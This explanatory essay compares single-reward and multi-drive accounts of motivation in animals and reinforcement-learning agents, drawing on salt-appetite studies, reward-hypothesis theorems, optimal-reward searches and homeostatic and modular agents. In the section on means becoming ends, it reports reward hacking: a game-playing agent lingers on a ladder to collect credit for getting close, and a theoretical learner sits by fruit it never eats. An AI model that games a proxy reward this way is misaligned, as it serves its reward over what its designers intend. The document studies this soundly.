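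In the second half of the session, brine followed each appearance of the salt lever. The rats now liked the brine, but tasting it didn't make them any keener on the lever. Some days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, they lost some of their interest in the lever, even though they hadn't tasted the concentrated brine since the test.

A value estimate built from past rewards cannot explain this, because every past reward from the salt lever had been negative. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, has a formula in which the body's current state changes a stored value. For salt it is roughly

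Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

where r is the learned value of what the cue predicts and κ stands for the state of the brain at that moment. If nothing has changed since training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the learned value stands. If r is −1 and a salt shortage raises κ to 20, the first two terms come to about 2, and the cue has become attractive.

Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped write the formula, think it describes the size of the change but not the process behind it. The formula cannot determine that κ should rise for the salt lever but not for the sugar lever. To make that distinction, the brain must have stored what the lever predicted, a salty taste, as well as how bad that taste was.

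A planner with one scalar reward could behave like these rats, but only if it could apply its current reward function to the predicted taste. AlphaZero, which plays board games, can do the equivalent because it has the rules, so it can look up the true result of any position it imagines. MuZero instead has to learn to predict rewards from the ones it has received. A rat built like MuZero would have expected the salt to be disgusting, since it always had been, or at best would have been uncertain.

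Byrnes explains the result with a single reward and the visceral predictions. The lever triggers a prediction of salt whatever the state of the rat's body. This prediction reaches the steering subsystem, where innate circuits treat expected salt as good if the body lacks it and as bad otherwise. Dayan and Berridge consider an even simpler mechanism, dating back to Pavlov, in which the cue partly activates the sensory regions that respond to the taste. Neither mechanism needs elaborate foresight. Wirsig and Grill found in 1982 that rats without a neocortex could still change how they acted on what they had learned about salt once they needed it.

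So the experiment is strong evidence that specific predictions survive learning, and much weaker evidence that the brain has separate rewards. It used only a dozen rats, but earlier studies had similar results. For instance, salt-deprived rats return to places where they once came across salt.

None of this explains why rats reacted at once to salt but had to learn about sugar water. Byrnes suspects the reason is timing. The salt lever stayed out for 8 seconds, and the brine arrived just as it withdrew. To get sugar water, a rat had to press a lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that visceral predictions extend only seconds before an outcome, while valence predictions extend much further back. His example is a man whose crush will date him once he has a real job. Months later the hope still motivates him to spell-check a cover letter, but doing so doesn't make him blush.

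One of Balleine's results fits this well. Rats that had learned to press the lever while very hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but did not open the flap to the food. Their lack of hunger affected only this last step before eating.

Dayan and Berridge put more weight on another difference, which is that the salt rats were reacting to a cue, while the thirsty rats were deciding whether an action was worth taking. The brain may evaluate cues and actions differently. Dayan and Berridge also discuss a suggestion by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues that the thirsty rats' planning system did have the new value, but its estimate was less certain than that of an older habit, so the habit controlled their behavior. These explanations are compatible, so evidence for one would not refute the others.

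The brain measurements don't decide the matter either. In a separate group of 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that marks recent neural activity. Its level in the midbrain region that contains many dopamine neurons rose by more than 450 percent when a salt-deprived rat saw the salt lever, whereas deprivation alone produced no significant rise. This suggests that dopamine signals reflect current need as well as past reward. But according to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of those neurons, had no effect on rats' appetite for salt, although it changed how much water they drank. The needs for salt and water may therefore affect behavior by partly different routes.

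### How much one number can express

AI researchers have debated whether a single reward is enough to capture every goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of one reward signal. Silver and colleagues went further in 2021 and proposed that all the abilities that make up intelligence can be understood as serving that kind of maximization. If they are right, a summed reward could in principle capture anything an animal wants.

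Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among lotteries over histories. A single reward that depends only on the latest experience can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

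- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers food to water, it also prefers a coin flip between food and salt to the same coin flip between water and salt.
- *Continuity*: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
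- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same experience *t* in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on *t*.

The first four are the standard conditions for coherent preferences, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. With the fifth, the value u of a history comes apart one step at a time:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here *t·h* is the history *h* with the experience *t* placed before it.

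Thirst violates the fifth condition. If a thirsty rat's first drink is worth 3, a second drink is worth nothing, and a meal is worth 2, then a drink beats a meal by 1. But if the rat has a drink before either one, the totals are 3 for drink-then-drink and 5 for drink-then-meal, so the drink option is now worse by 2. The factor γ would have to be −2, which the condition doesn't allow. Counting thirst as part of what the rat observes fixes this, because drinking while thirsty and drinking while full become different experiences with different rewards. Real brains are well placed to do this, since the neurons that signal thirst are in the same steering subsystem that Byrnes credits with computing reward.

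Hard limits cause a different problem, because a goal that includes one cannot always be reduced to a single reward. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible, on condition that its expected water balance stays at zero or above. It will choose 1 unit of food with a water balance of 0 over 3 units of food with a water balance of −1. Now suppose each option happens with only 50% probability, and otherwise the animal visits a stream that gives no food and a water balance of +2. The first option now gives an expected 0.5 food and a water balance of 1, and the second gives 1.5 food and a water balance of 0.5. Both meet the limit, so the animal now prefers the second. Mixing both options with the same alternative has reversed its preference, which violates independence, so no single reward can represent it. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to make this point.

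In 2021 David Abel and colleagues had already found goals that no reward based only on the current situation can express. In one, an agent chooses between two actions in each of two situations, and any policy that picks a different action in each is acceptable. Whether an action is good in one situation therefore depends on what the agent does in the other. Bowling and colleagues show that this goal breaks their fifth condition. Abel's group later showed that redefining the situations can fix this example, much as adding thirst fixed the rat example.

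*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, shows that if we assume only the standard rationality conditions and preferences that don't depend on the past, an agent may need both a reward and a second signal that multiplies the value of what comes later. A plain sum of rewards is enough only if, roughly, each experience adds the same amount of value whatever happens around it.

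Completeness is the condition that people most often doubt in everyday life. The philosopher Ruth Chang discusses whether anyone can rank justice against mercy. Being unable to rank them is different from being indifferent between them. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), encoding a goal as a reward rules out values that cannot be compared. The paper recommends only keeping this restriction in mind and staying open to other ways of describing goals.

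These theorems concern what one number could represent. Even if one number could represent an animal's goal, its brain might use five. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, describe a rat in a maze that prefers one set of routes when hungry and another when thirsty. They treat these as different goals, each of which changes how the rat divides up the maze. Someone who prefers a summed reward could instead say the rat has one goal and a reward that takes its thirst into account. The rat's choices fit both descriptions, and only experiments on what its brain stores could favor one.

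### A common currency in the brain

The best argument for a single scale is that the brain has to choose. A person can't both stay on the couch and go to the gym, so the brain has to weigh comfort against health somehow. Byrnes thinks one overall reward signal would solve this, and says he has heard no other solution that makes sense to him. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists the many objectives of even a simple bacterium, including moving toward useful chemicals and regulating its water balance, temperature and acidity. Byrnes speculates that a bacterium might still combine food, toxins and temperature into one measure of how it is doing, and change direction more often when that measure worsens.

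But a brain could also resolve conflicts between drives without putting them on a common scale. A starving mouse may go out into the open because hunger has weakened its fear, without its brain adding the two drives together. A fixed order of priority would work too, and it would violate the continuity condition, since no amount of a lower-priority good could make up for a lack of a higher-priority one.

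Neuroscientists call the single-scale idea a *common currency*. In *The Root of All Value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) pooled brain-imaging studies and found a region of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, whose activity tracked the value of several different kinds of reward. One would expect this if the brain converted them all to one scale before choosing. But a brain scanner measures blood flow across many neurons at once, so separate neurons for food and money could lie side by side in the same region and look like one signal.

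In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain may not represent value on a single scale by default. An animal could learn directly which action to take in each situation by strengthening what worked, and people often choose by rules of thumb that never assign an option a number. These choices would still look to an economist as though they maximized something. On this view, a neuron whose firing rises with value may be responding to something else correlated with value. Hayden and Niv show that the evidence for a common currency is weaker than it looks, but not that the brain lacks one.

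Behavioral experiments provide evidence for both sides. Dayan and Berridge point out that animals can treat the absence of something bad much like the arrival of something good, which suggests that the two share a common scale. A cue for one food can also make an animal work harder for a different food. However, this effect is usually stronger when the two rewards are similar, and similarity should not matter if the brain converts all rewards into a single common currency.

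Experiments on blocking give clear evidence that brains learn from more than the value of a reward. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then starts to appear with the light, the rat learns little about the tone because it already expects the food. McDannald and colleagues found in 2011 that the rat does learn about the tone if the food changes to another that it likes equally well. The rat's brain registered the change in food even though the total reward was what the rat expected. δ was zero, so a learner that used only δ would have learned nothing about the tone.

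The second premise is therefore only partly secure. Separate predictions do survive learning, at least over a few seconds, but they may not separately teach the animal what to pursue. If Byrnes is right, a child who drinks juice with her grandmother every afternoon can form separate expectations of sweetness and company, but the reward that makes her want those afternoons is a single total, with no information about how much of it came from the sugar.

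## Why evolution would build many drives instead of one measure of fitness

It is not obvious why evolution gave the brain so many drives. Natural selection favors traits that increase an animal's number of surviving descendants, counting those of close relatives too, a quantity biologists call *inclusive fitness*. The simplest reward function would reward an animal for increases in its fitness and leave everything else to learning. The animal would learn for itself that eating, drinking and avoiding leopards increase its fitness. Four arguments explain why this would fail, though not all of them show that the brain needs *many* drives.

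### Four arguments against rewarding fitness itself

An animal can learn only from events that its nervous system registers. No sense organ can register fitness, because fitness is a count of descendants, some of whom will be born after the animal's death and some of whom belong to its siblings. The nearest substitute would be a reward at the birth of each child, which comes far too late. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, estimates in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that human reproduction lies around 10¹¹ neural clock cycles after birth, or about thirty years at a hundred cycles a second. If a learner multiplies a reward's value by 0.99 for each step of delay, a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 at 100 steps away and about 0.00004 at 1,000 steps away. A discount factor closer to 1 would help with the delay, but there would still be too few rewards to learn from. A mother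 of three would have three rewards from which to work out which of her choices, over a billion seconds or so, had mattered. A usable reward therefore has to respond to something much closer to the behavior, such as a mouthful of food.

An animal also can't learn from a fatal mistake, such as walking off a cliff, so some protection must be in place at birth. Byrnes extends this argument to an animal's choice of where to live, since a small animal in the wrong spot may freeze, drown or get eaten. He expects every mobile animal to find certain sights, sounds and smells appealing from the start, so that it spends more time in good places. A camouflaged animal, for instance, might like standing on a background that matches its skin.

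This argument supports innate machinery more strongly than innate *rewards*. A reflex is enough to pull a child's hand off a hot stove. Pain also makes the child avoid stoves later, including ones that look different from the first. The argument applies less to AI, because a program can crash a simulated aircraft thousands of times and start again.

The third argument, which Byrnes makes about mice and birds, is that genes cannot point to a concept that the cortex has yet to learn. They can build a receptor for sugar but not a detector for a loyal friend. Innate detectors also have to be simple, because humans have only about 25,000 genes. Even the innate human response to faces may depend on a very crude detector. Byrnes thinks the brainstem's face detector just detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

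Detectors this simple each cover only a small part of what keeps an animal alive. Sweetness is a sign of energy but not of water, predators or mates, so evolution would have to add detectors for those too, and the animal would end up with many drives. Engineers would face the same difficulty if they tried to reward a brain-like AI for human welfare, which, like fitness, has no fixed sensory sign.

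*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) bases the last argument on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that reaching a goal usually means keeping many interconnected variables within limits. An animal dies if its temperature, water or energy leaves a certain range, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. The variables also interact in more ways than any brain could calculate. An animal therefore needs separate checks on separate variables.

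Heylighen combines this with an idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who called such checks *vicarious selectors*. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, so the taste stands in for natural selection with much less harm to the animal. Selectors make mistakes, since some poisonous fruit is sweet. But lineages that keep making the same mistake die out, and evolution has added further selectors that correct the early ones. Later selectors tend to help animals avoid harm further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while sight and memory let it walk around the bush.

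Heylighen concludes that this system never combines its judgments into a one-dimensional utility function. But Ashby's point shows only that the brain needs many inputs. The brain could still add them into one reward that drops steeply whenever any variable nears its limit. None of the four arguments rules this out.

### Searching for the best reward

Computer scientists have turned the question into an experiment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the fitness that a designer or evolution cares about from the reward that the learner receives, and then look for the reward that produces the most fitness:

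r* = the reward function r that maximizes the average of F(h)

Here *h* is the whole life history of an agent that learns from r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, which the agent never observes, and the average runs over many environments.

In their Hungry-Thirsty world, the agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner always has food and another has water. These corners vary from one life to the next but stay the same within a life. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and it gains one point of fitness for each step it is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so after about ten steps on average.

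The agent is a simple one. It keeps a table of value estimates for each combination of location, hunger, thirst and action, and updates it much as the child updated her estimates of the juice pouch. It lives for 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The winner did not match fitness:

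| State | Fitness gained per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent spends nearly all its time hungry, so the difference between the top two rows is the important one. Its reward is 0.04 lower when it is thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and the benefit peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but made it drink so much that it ate too little.

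The agent could have learned the value of water from food alone if it had unlimited time. The thirst penalty saves that time by building in the fact that water helps, which is true in every environment. The agent still has to learn where the water is, since that changes from life to life. Similarly, innate drives build in what is true in every environment, while learned motivations reflect what changes.

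A second world produced something like curiosity. Food is kept in two boxes and escapes one step after the agent opens a box, so the agent has to eat immediately. Open boxes close again with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a reward of −0.05 for being hungry, but only −0.01 while a box was half open. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and it already knew what to do when food appeared. The agent with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point.

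Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), analyze the same world further. When food was available throughout life, the best reward function gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having a box half open. Agents with this function ran back and forth between the boxes, while agents with a fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Running was better because the trip took fewer than ten steps on average and a box took about ten to close.

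The best reward was certain to do at least as well as the fitness-based ones, because the search included them. The experiments also showed how small and specific the useful extra rewards were. However, the searches tried preset values one by one, unlike evolution, and the worlds were tiny. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, aim for more realism by simulating a population in which agents are born and die.

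Two features of the experiments limit what they imply about brain-like AI. First, the best reward was always a single number that depended on both hunger and thirst, so the results are consistent with a summed reward. Second, the extra terms helped because the learner was weak. An agent with a good world model could plan a trip to the water without any penalty for thirst, as long as it understood that thirst would stop it from eating.

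### When a means becomes an end

An animal with a drive for water wants water for its own sake, whether or not drinking will help it reproduce. This causes no trouble as long as drinking does help it reproduce.

The drive for sweet food has stayed the same, but it promotes fitness less reliably now that refined sugar is common. For most of human history, a sweet taste was a decent sign of ripe fruit, which also contains fiber and vitamins and is available for only part of the year. Refined sugar provides the taste without the fiber and vitamins, and a child can have it in a juice pouch every afternoon. The juice gives her as much reward as a ripe fig would, so she isn't misreading her reward when she wants it.

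A proxy for timing can also fail without any change in the animal. Caribou in West Greenland travel to their calving grounds in spring on a schedule that largely follows day length, which used to be a good predictor of when fresh plants would appear there. But the plants respond to temperature, and as springs have warmed, they have come up earlier and the caribou's schedule has not kept pace. Day length triggers the journey but may not be rewarding to the caribou, so it is an outdated signal more than an outdated reward.

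A proxy can also fail in an unchanged environment, if the learner is good enough at maximizing it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this for a three-state example, which a monkey and a fruit tree can illustrate. The monkey waits on the ground, with a reward of 0, and at each moment there is a 1 in 100 chance that it can climb to ripe fruit. Climbing has a reward of -1. At the next moment it can eat the fruit, for a reward of 100, and go back to waiting. A full round takes 102 moments on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per moment, which is the most the monkey can achieve.

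Now suppose the monkey also has an innate reward of 5 for being up in the tree. A full round earns 105, or about 1.03 per moment, while staying in the tree earns 5 at every moment. A monkey that maximizes its reward will sit beside the fruit forever without eating it. Measured by what climbing really costs, it gets −1 per moment, the worst possible result. Any bonus above about 0.99 has the same effect, even though the fruit is worth 100.

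Marklund and colleagues describe the general case as a mixture. Let r be the true reward, V the long-run value of each state under the best policy, and r̂ the reward that the learner actually gets. The learner's reward *conflates* reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and up to 1. Their theorem is that in the three-state example, however small a fixed β is, a learner that maximizes r̂ does as badly as possible once the final reward is large enough and the chance of reaching it small enough. They trace the danger to two properties of the environment. The best states are hard to revisit, and there are stepping stones that the learner can occupy for as long as it likes.

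The theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real cases. But looser versions of the problem do occur. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a program has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. One program that learned from a reward function based on human feedback stayed at the top rung because the reward function gave credit for getting close. Such errors arise easily when a system learns rewards from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables or may only want to be healthy, and the choice alone is not enough to determine which.

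This result is consistent with the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, because the theorem concerns a learner that finds the best long-run policy for its reward, while the agent on the grid had a limited life and a plain table of values. Rewards for intermediate steps speed up a weak learner but become more dangerous as the learner gets better at maximizing them. Even the weak agent showed a mild form of this problem when too strong a reward for drinking kept it from eating.

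There is a known way to reward progress safely. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, where Φ is any score for how promising a situation is. The learner gains when it moves closer and pays the gain back when it moves away, so it earns nothing by lingering on the top rung. A thirst drive that rewards only the relief of thirst has a similar safeguard, but a plain liking for sweetness does not.

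### One or two general drives

Cannell accepts that fitness is too distant to learn from, but he thinks humans learn mostly from one general substitute, and that much of the apparent variety in human motivation comes from it.

The substitute is *empowerment*, which roughly means having many options open. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, defines it as the information capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses. In symbols, the empowerment of a situation is

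max I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's next action or series of actions, S′ is what it senses afterwards, I measures how much information one carries about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a certain result, this is just the logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can reach. An animal on open ground that can stay put or step in four directions can reach five squares, which gives it log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three squares and has about 1.6 bits. A dead animal has 0.

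Programs whose only reward is an approximation of empowerment have learned to walk, open doors, use keys and escape from predators in simulated worlds. Cannell argues that wealth, knowledge, social status and even fun all increase empowerment, so people would come to want them without a separate drive for each. Curiosity fits this account too, because an agent that cannot predict what its actions will do cannot control much. Cannell thinks hunger, thirst and pain switch off too quickly once satisfied to train most of a brain. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction, love and empathy.

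There is a theoretical case for a built-in drive to explore. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learner, evaluates every possible future and so needs no separate drive to explore. No real machine can do that, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) points out that a practical agent may get stuck with a mediocre policy unless something makes it seek varied experience.

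There is good evidence that animals are innately curious, and don't explore only because exploring has led to food in the past, as psychologists once thought. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that it brings rewards. Animals also lose interest in a learned reward if it stops leading to anything, but they don't lose interest in exploring.

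Byrnes agrees that curiosity is innate but rejects empowerment as a theory of the other drives, mainly because he thinks a baby has no way to calculate what will empower it. Whether lock picks are useful to carry depends on whether you will spend the day in a city or on a mountain, and a newborn knows even less than that about its future. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Byrnes infers that bats have an innate urge to flap and that babies have innate urges to grasp, stand and walk. Cannell replies that because their arms differ, an agent exploring what it can control would flap in a bat's body and wave its limbs in a baby's.

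Byrnes also objects that the theory explains little even where it is correct. A fear of heights keeps a person's options open, but one can just as well say it prevents falls. Neither description helps a neuroscientist find the circuit. He thinks evolution installed a set of specific drives that together approximate a drive for empowerment, and such approximations stop working in new environments, as the taste for sugar has.

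The cleanest evidence for deciding between specific drives and a general one would be what a young animal does before it has any relevant experience. An animal with specific drives should favor the movements typical of its species over others that give it just as much control, while an animal with only a general drive should show no such preference. An experimenter could test this by giving a newborn a new tool that it can operate as easily as its own hands. Byrnes concedes that babies would eventually learn to use such a tool, so the experiment would need to measure what they try first.

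People also act on motives that reduce their options. Some pursue revenge until it ruins their lives, and many get angry at fictional characters, whom they cannot influence. Specific drives explain this easily, but a defender of empowerment has to say that people learn a rough rule and apply it too widely. Rats without a cortex still play with one another, which is hard to explain as the result of a sophisticated estimate of future options.

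Heritability does not settle whether the desire for status is innate. Byrnes argues that if people wanted status only because it was useful, genes should not make some people care about it much more than others of the same intelligence. Cannell answers that genes could set the balance between curiosity and empowerment, which could then affect how much a child cares about status. Evidence that genes strengthened the desire for status without affecting anything else would favor Byrnes. A cluster of cells in the hypothalamus whose stimulation made people feel important would favor him even more strongly, but he says he knows of none.

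The general view would gain support if a single change to an animal's brain raised or lowered play, exploration and status-seeking together, because one mechanism would then probably lie behind all three. It would also gain support if a simulated learner with only curiosity, empowerment and a few bodily needs developed the behavior of a particular species at about the right age. So far such programs have learned to walk and to use keys, but many other sets of drives could produce those skills too.

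The experiments on mice already favor specific drives for hunger and thirst, and Cannell does not dispute that these exist. Cannell also thought Byrnes's suggestion that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of code sounded reasonable. They disagree mainly about social motives such as status, fairness and revenge.

Cannell and Byrnes disagree less about AI. Cannell thinks curiosity and empowerment would be enough to make an AI powerful, though not to make it safe. Byrnes's list of drives for a powerful system keeps curiosity but replaces empowerment with a drive to pay attention to people and their language. He includes this drive because an AI with curiosity alone might spend forever studying the patterns that a simple mathematical rule can generate.

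## Models of agents that balance several needs

Researchers have built simulated animals to study how a creature with several drives and one body might choose what to do. In some models, one learner receives a single reward computed from all the needs. In others, each need has its own learner, and the learners compete for control of the body. If separate learners worked much better, evolution might have favored something like a group of agents inside one brain, and an AI with many drives might develop the same way.

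### Reward as a fall in need

The single-reward design has a well-developed theory, called homeostatic reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat the state of an animal's body as a point in a space with one axis for each thing the body regulates, such as glucose, temperature or the concentration of the blood. One point in this space, the set point, is ideal. The animal's *drive* is its distance from that point:

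D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable *i*, hᵢ* is its ideal level, and *n* and *m* are constants. The reward for an event is the amount by which it shortens the distance:

r = D(before) − D(after)

In this theory, "drive" means the total distance, and an innate drive such as hunger or thirst is only one part of it.

If *n* and *m* both equal 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose a rat is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its distance from the set point is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Eating three units of food would leave only the water deficit, a distance of 4, so the reward is 1. Drinking three units of water would leave deficits of 3 and 1, a distance of √10 or about 3.16, so the reward is about 1.84.

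The rat will therefore prefer the water, although the model contains no rule about urgency, because squaring the deficits makes the larger one count for more. For a tiny amount of food or water, the reward per unit is the deficit divided by the total distance, which is 0.6 for food and 0.8 for water. After one unit of water the two deficits are equal, so the next unit of either gives the same reward.

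Each need also changes the value of satisfying the others. If the rat were not thirsty at all, the same meal would have a reward of 3 instead of 1. Keramati and Gutkin cite real cases of this interference, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behavior and a calcium shortage reducing an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

Straight-line distance does not fit some facts about appetite, because it would give a rat with no other needs the same reward for a mouthful of food however hungry the rat was. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make *n* larger than *m*, and both larger than 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the deficit, so reducing the deficit from 4 to 3 gives a reward of 7, and reducing it from 1 to 0 gives a reward of 1.

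This version of the rat also avoids gambles. At a deficit of 2, one guaranteed unit of food gives a reward of 3. A coin flip between two units and nothing gives a reward of either 4 or 0, for an average of 2. Keramati and Gutkin think such caution makes biological sense, because a rare but severe shortage can kill an animal while frequent small ones do not.

### Keeping the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can over time, provided that it discounts later rewards. Rearranging the total reward shows why:

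Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

where Dₜ is the distance at step *t*. The animal cannot change D₀, its starting distance, so it can raise the total only by keeping the later distances small.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the last term vanishes. Suppose one rat goes straight from a distance of 5 to 0, and another drifts out to 10 before returning to 0. Without discounting, both collect a total reward of 5, although the second came much closer to death. If γ is 0.9, the first still collects 5, but the second collects −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4.

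The same arithmetic means that an animal cannot gain reward overall by starving itself to enjoy the next meal, because it loses more reward by growing hungry than it gets back by eating. In their review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note a formal link between the homeostatic reward and the safe way of rewarding progress that Ng, Harada and Russell found.

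A learner with this reward can also act before a need arises. Ethanol lowers body temperature, and one set of experiments gave animals a distinctive cue before each daily injection. Over eight days, the drop in their temperature shrank to nothing. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they must have been warming up in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response, because warming up early kept it closer to its set point over the whole day.

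Keramati and Gutkin also partly explain how animals can avoid fatal mistakes without having to learn from them. They simulated an agent that knew nothing, started 30 units from its set point, and could move its internal state up or down by one unit at a time. Random choices seldom run in one direction for long, and each step away from the set point is punishing, so the agent soon learned to turn back. Over a million trials, it was never more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents run for 1,500 trials each, the greatest distance was 61 units. This kind of learning works for dangers that build up gradually, such as cold, but not for sudden ones, such as falling off a cliff.

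The proof of stability holds only if the brain correctly estimates what a meal will do for the body. Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain makes this estimate from the meal's taste and smell. In an experiment that supports them, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for another. Only the first group switched to the yellow key. Real animals' estimates are sometimes wrong, however. Saccharin tastes like a source of energy but has no calories, so an animal can keep earning reward from it without getting closer to its set point.

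Experiments on hunger neurons in mice give the theory mixed support. The neurons fall silent at the smell of food, so their activity behaves like an estimate of a meal's effect. But if a fall in need were itself the reward, mice should have pressed a lever to silence these neurons, and they did not.

In this theory, the learner receives a single scalar reward at each moment, which combines the body's many needs.

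### One network against four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared this design with one that has a separate learner for each need. The simulated animal lived on a grid with four resources that never ran out, each most plentiful at a different corner of a square ten steps across. The animal sensed its four internal levels and saw the amounts of each resource in its own cell and the eight around it. At each step it moved one cell, and each level rose by the amount of that resource in the new cell.

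Every level also fell by 0.004 per step. All four started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5, so they would have reached zero in 125 steps if the animal had found nothing. The animal had one life of 30,000 steps and had to learn during it.

The single learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates a value Q for each possible action. Its reward was the fall in the total distance, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2. The modular learner consisted of four smaller networks, each with a reward based on one need. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues tuned settings such as the discount factor for the single learner, then used the same settings for the modular learner, so tuning did not favor the modular design.

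The modular agent added up its networks' values for each action and took the action with the largest total:

Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a) + Q₄(s, a)

Suppose an agent has only two networks. The food network assigns 5 to west, 4 to north and 0 to east, and the water network assigns 0 to west, 4 to north and 5 to east. North has the highest total, with 8 against 5 each for west and east, although neither network rated it best.

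Learners of this kind also need to try actions at random, because they cannot learn the value of something they have never done. Both agents began by moving entirely at random, and Dulberg and colleagues varied the period over which random moves fell to 1 percent, from one step to 10,000. The single network did better with longer periods, but the modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks even with a one-step period. The modular agent also reached stable internal levels sooner, while the single network overshot its set points at first.

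Halfway through the agents' lives, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The single-network agent could no longer keep the other three needs balanced and showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent kept them steady. The researchers tested 50 agents of each design and show the differences in graphs, not as percentages.

The same four researchers extended the comparison in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Across a variety of simulated worlds, modular agents coped better when the world changed and kept regulating themselves well as the researchers added more competing needs. They attribute both results to the modular agents' exploration and more efficient representation of the problem. They also suggest that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having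 "multiple selves".

### Why the four networks did better

A modular agent explores as a side effect of pursuing its separate needs. When the food network controls the agent's behavior, the water network gets data from places that its own choices would have missed. Dulberg and colleagues describe this as one module's exploitation serving as exploration for another. An agent with a single network has only one estimate of the best action, so it can settle on the first decent spot it finds.

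If exploration is the main cause, though, separate needs are not essential. The single network in the 2022 experiment improved when it had longer to explore, and there are better ways to explore than moving at random at the start. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pislar and colleagues (2022) let a learner switch back and forth between exploring and exploiting, even within a single game, and found promising results on Atari video games.

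An agent can also have several learners that all receive the same reward. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes such ensembles as a promising way to help learners adapt to change without forgetting what they knew. One of them, bootstrapped DQN, trains several value functions on different samples of the same experience. These value functions disagree because they have learned from different events, and none of them represents a need such as hunger or thirst. The 2022 comparison did not include four networks that all learn from the total reward, so it cannot separate the benefit of several needs from the benefit of several learners.

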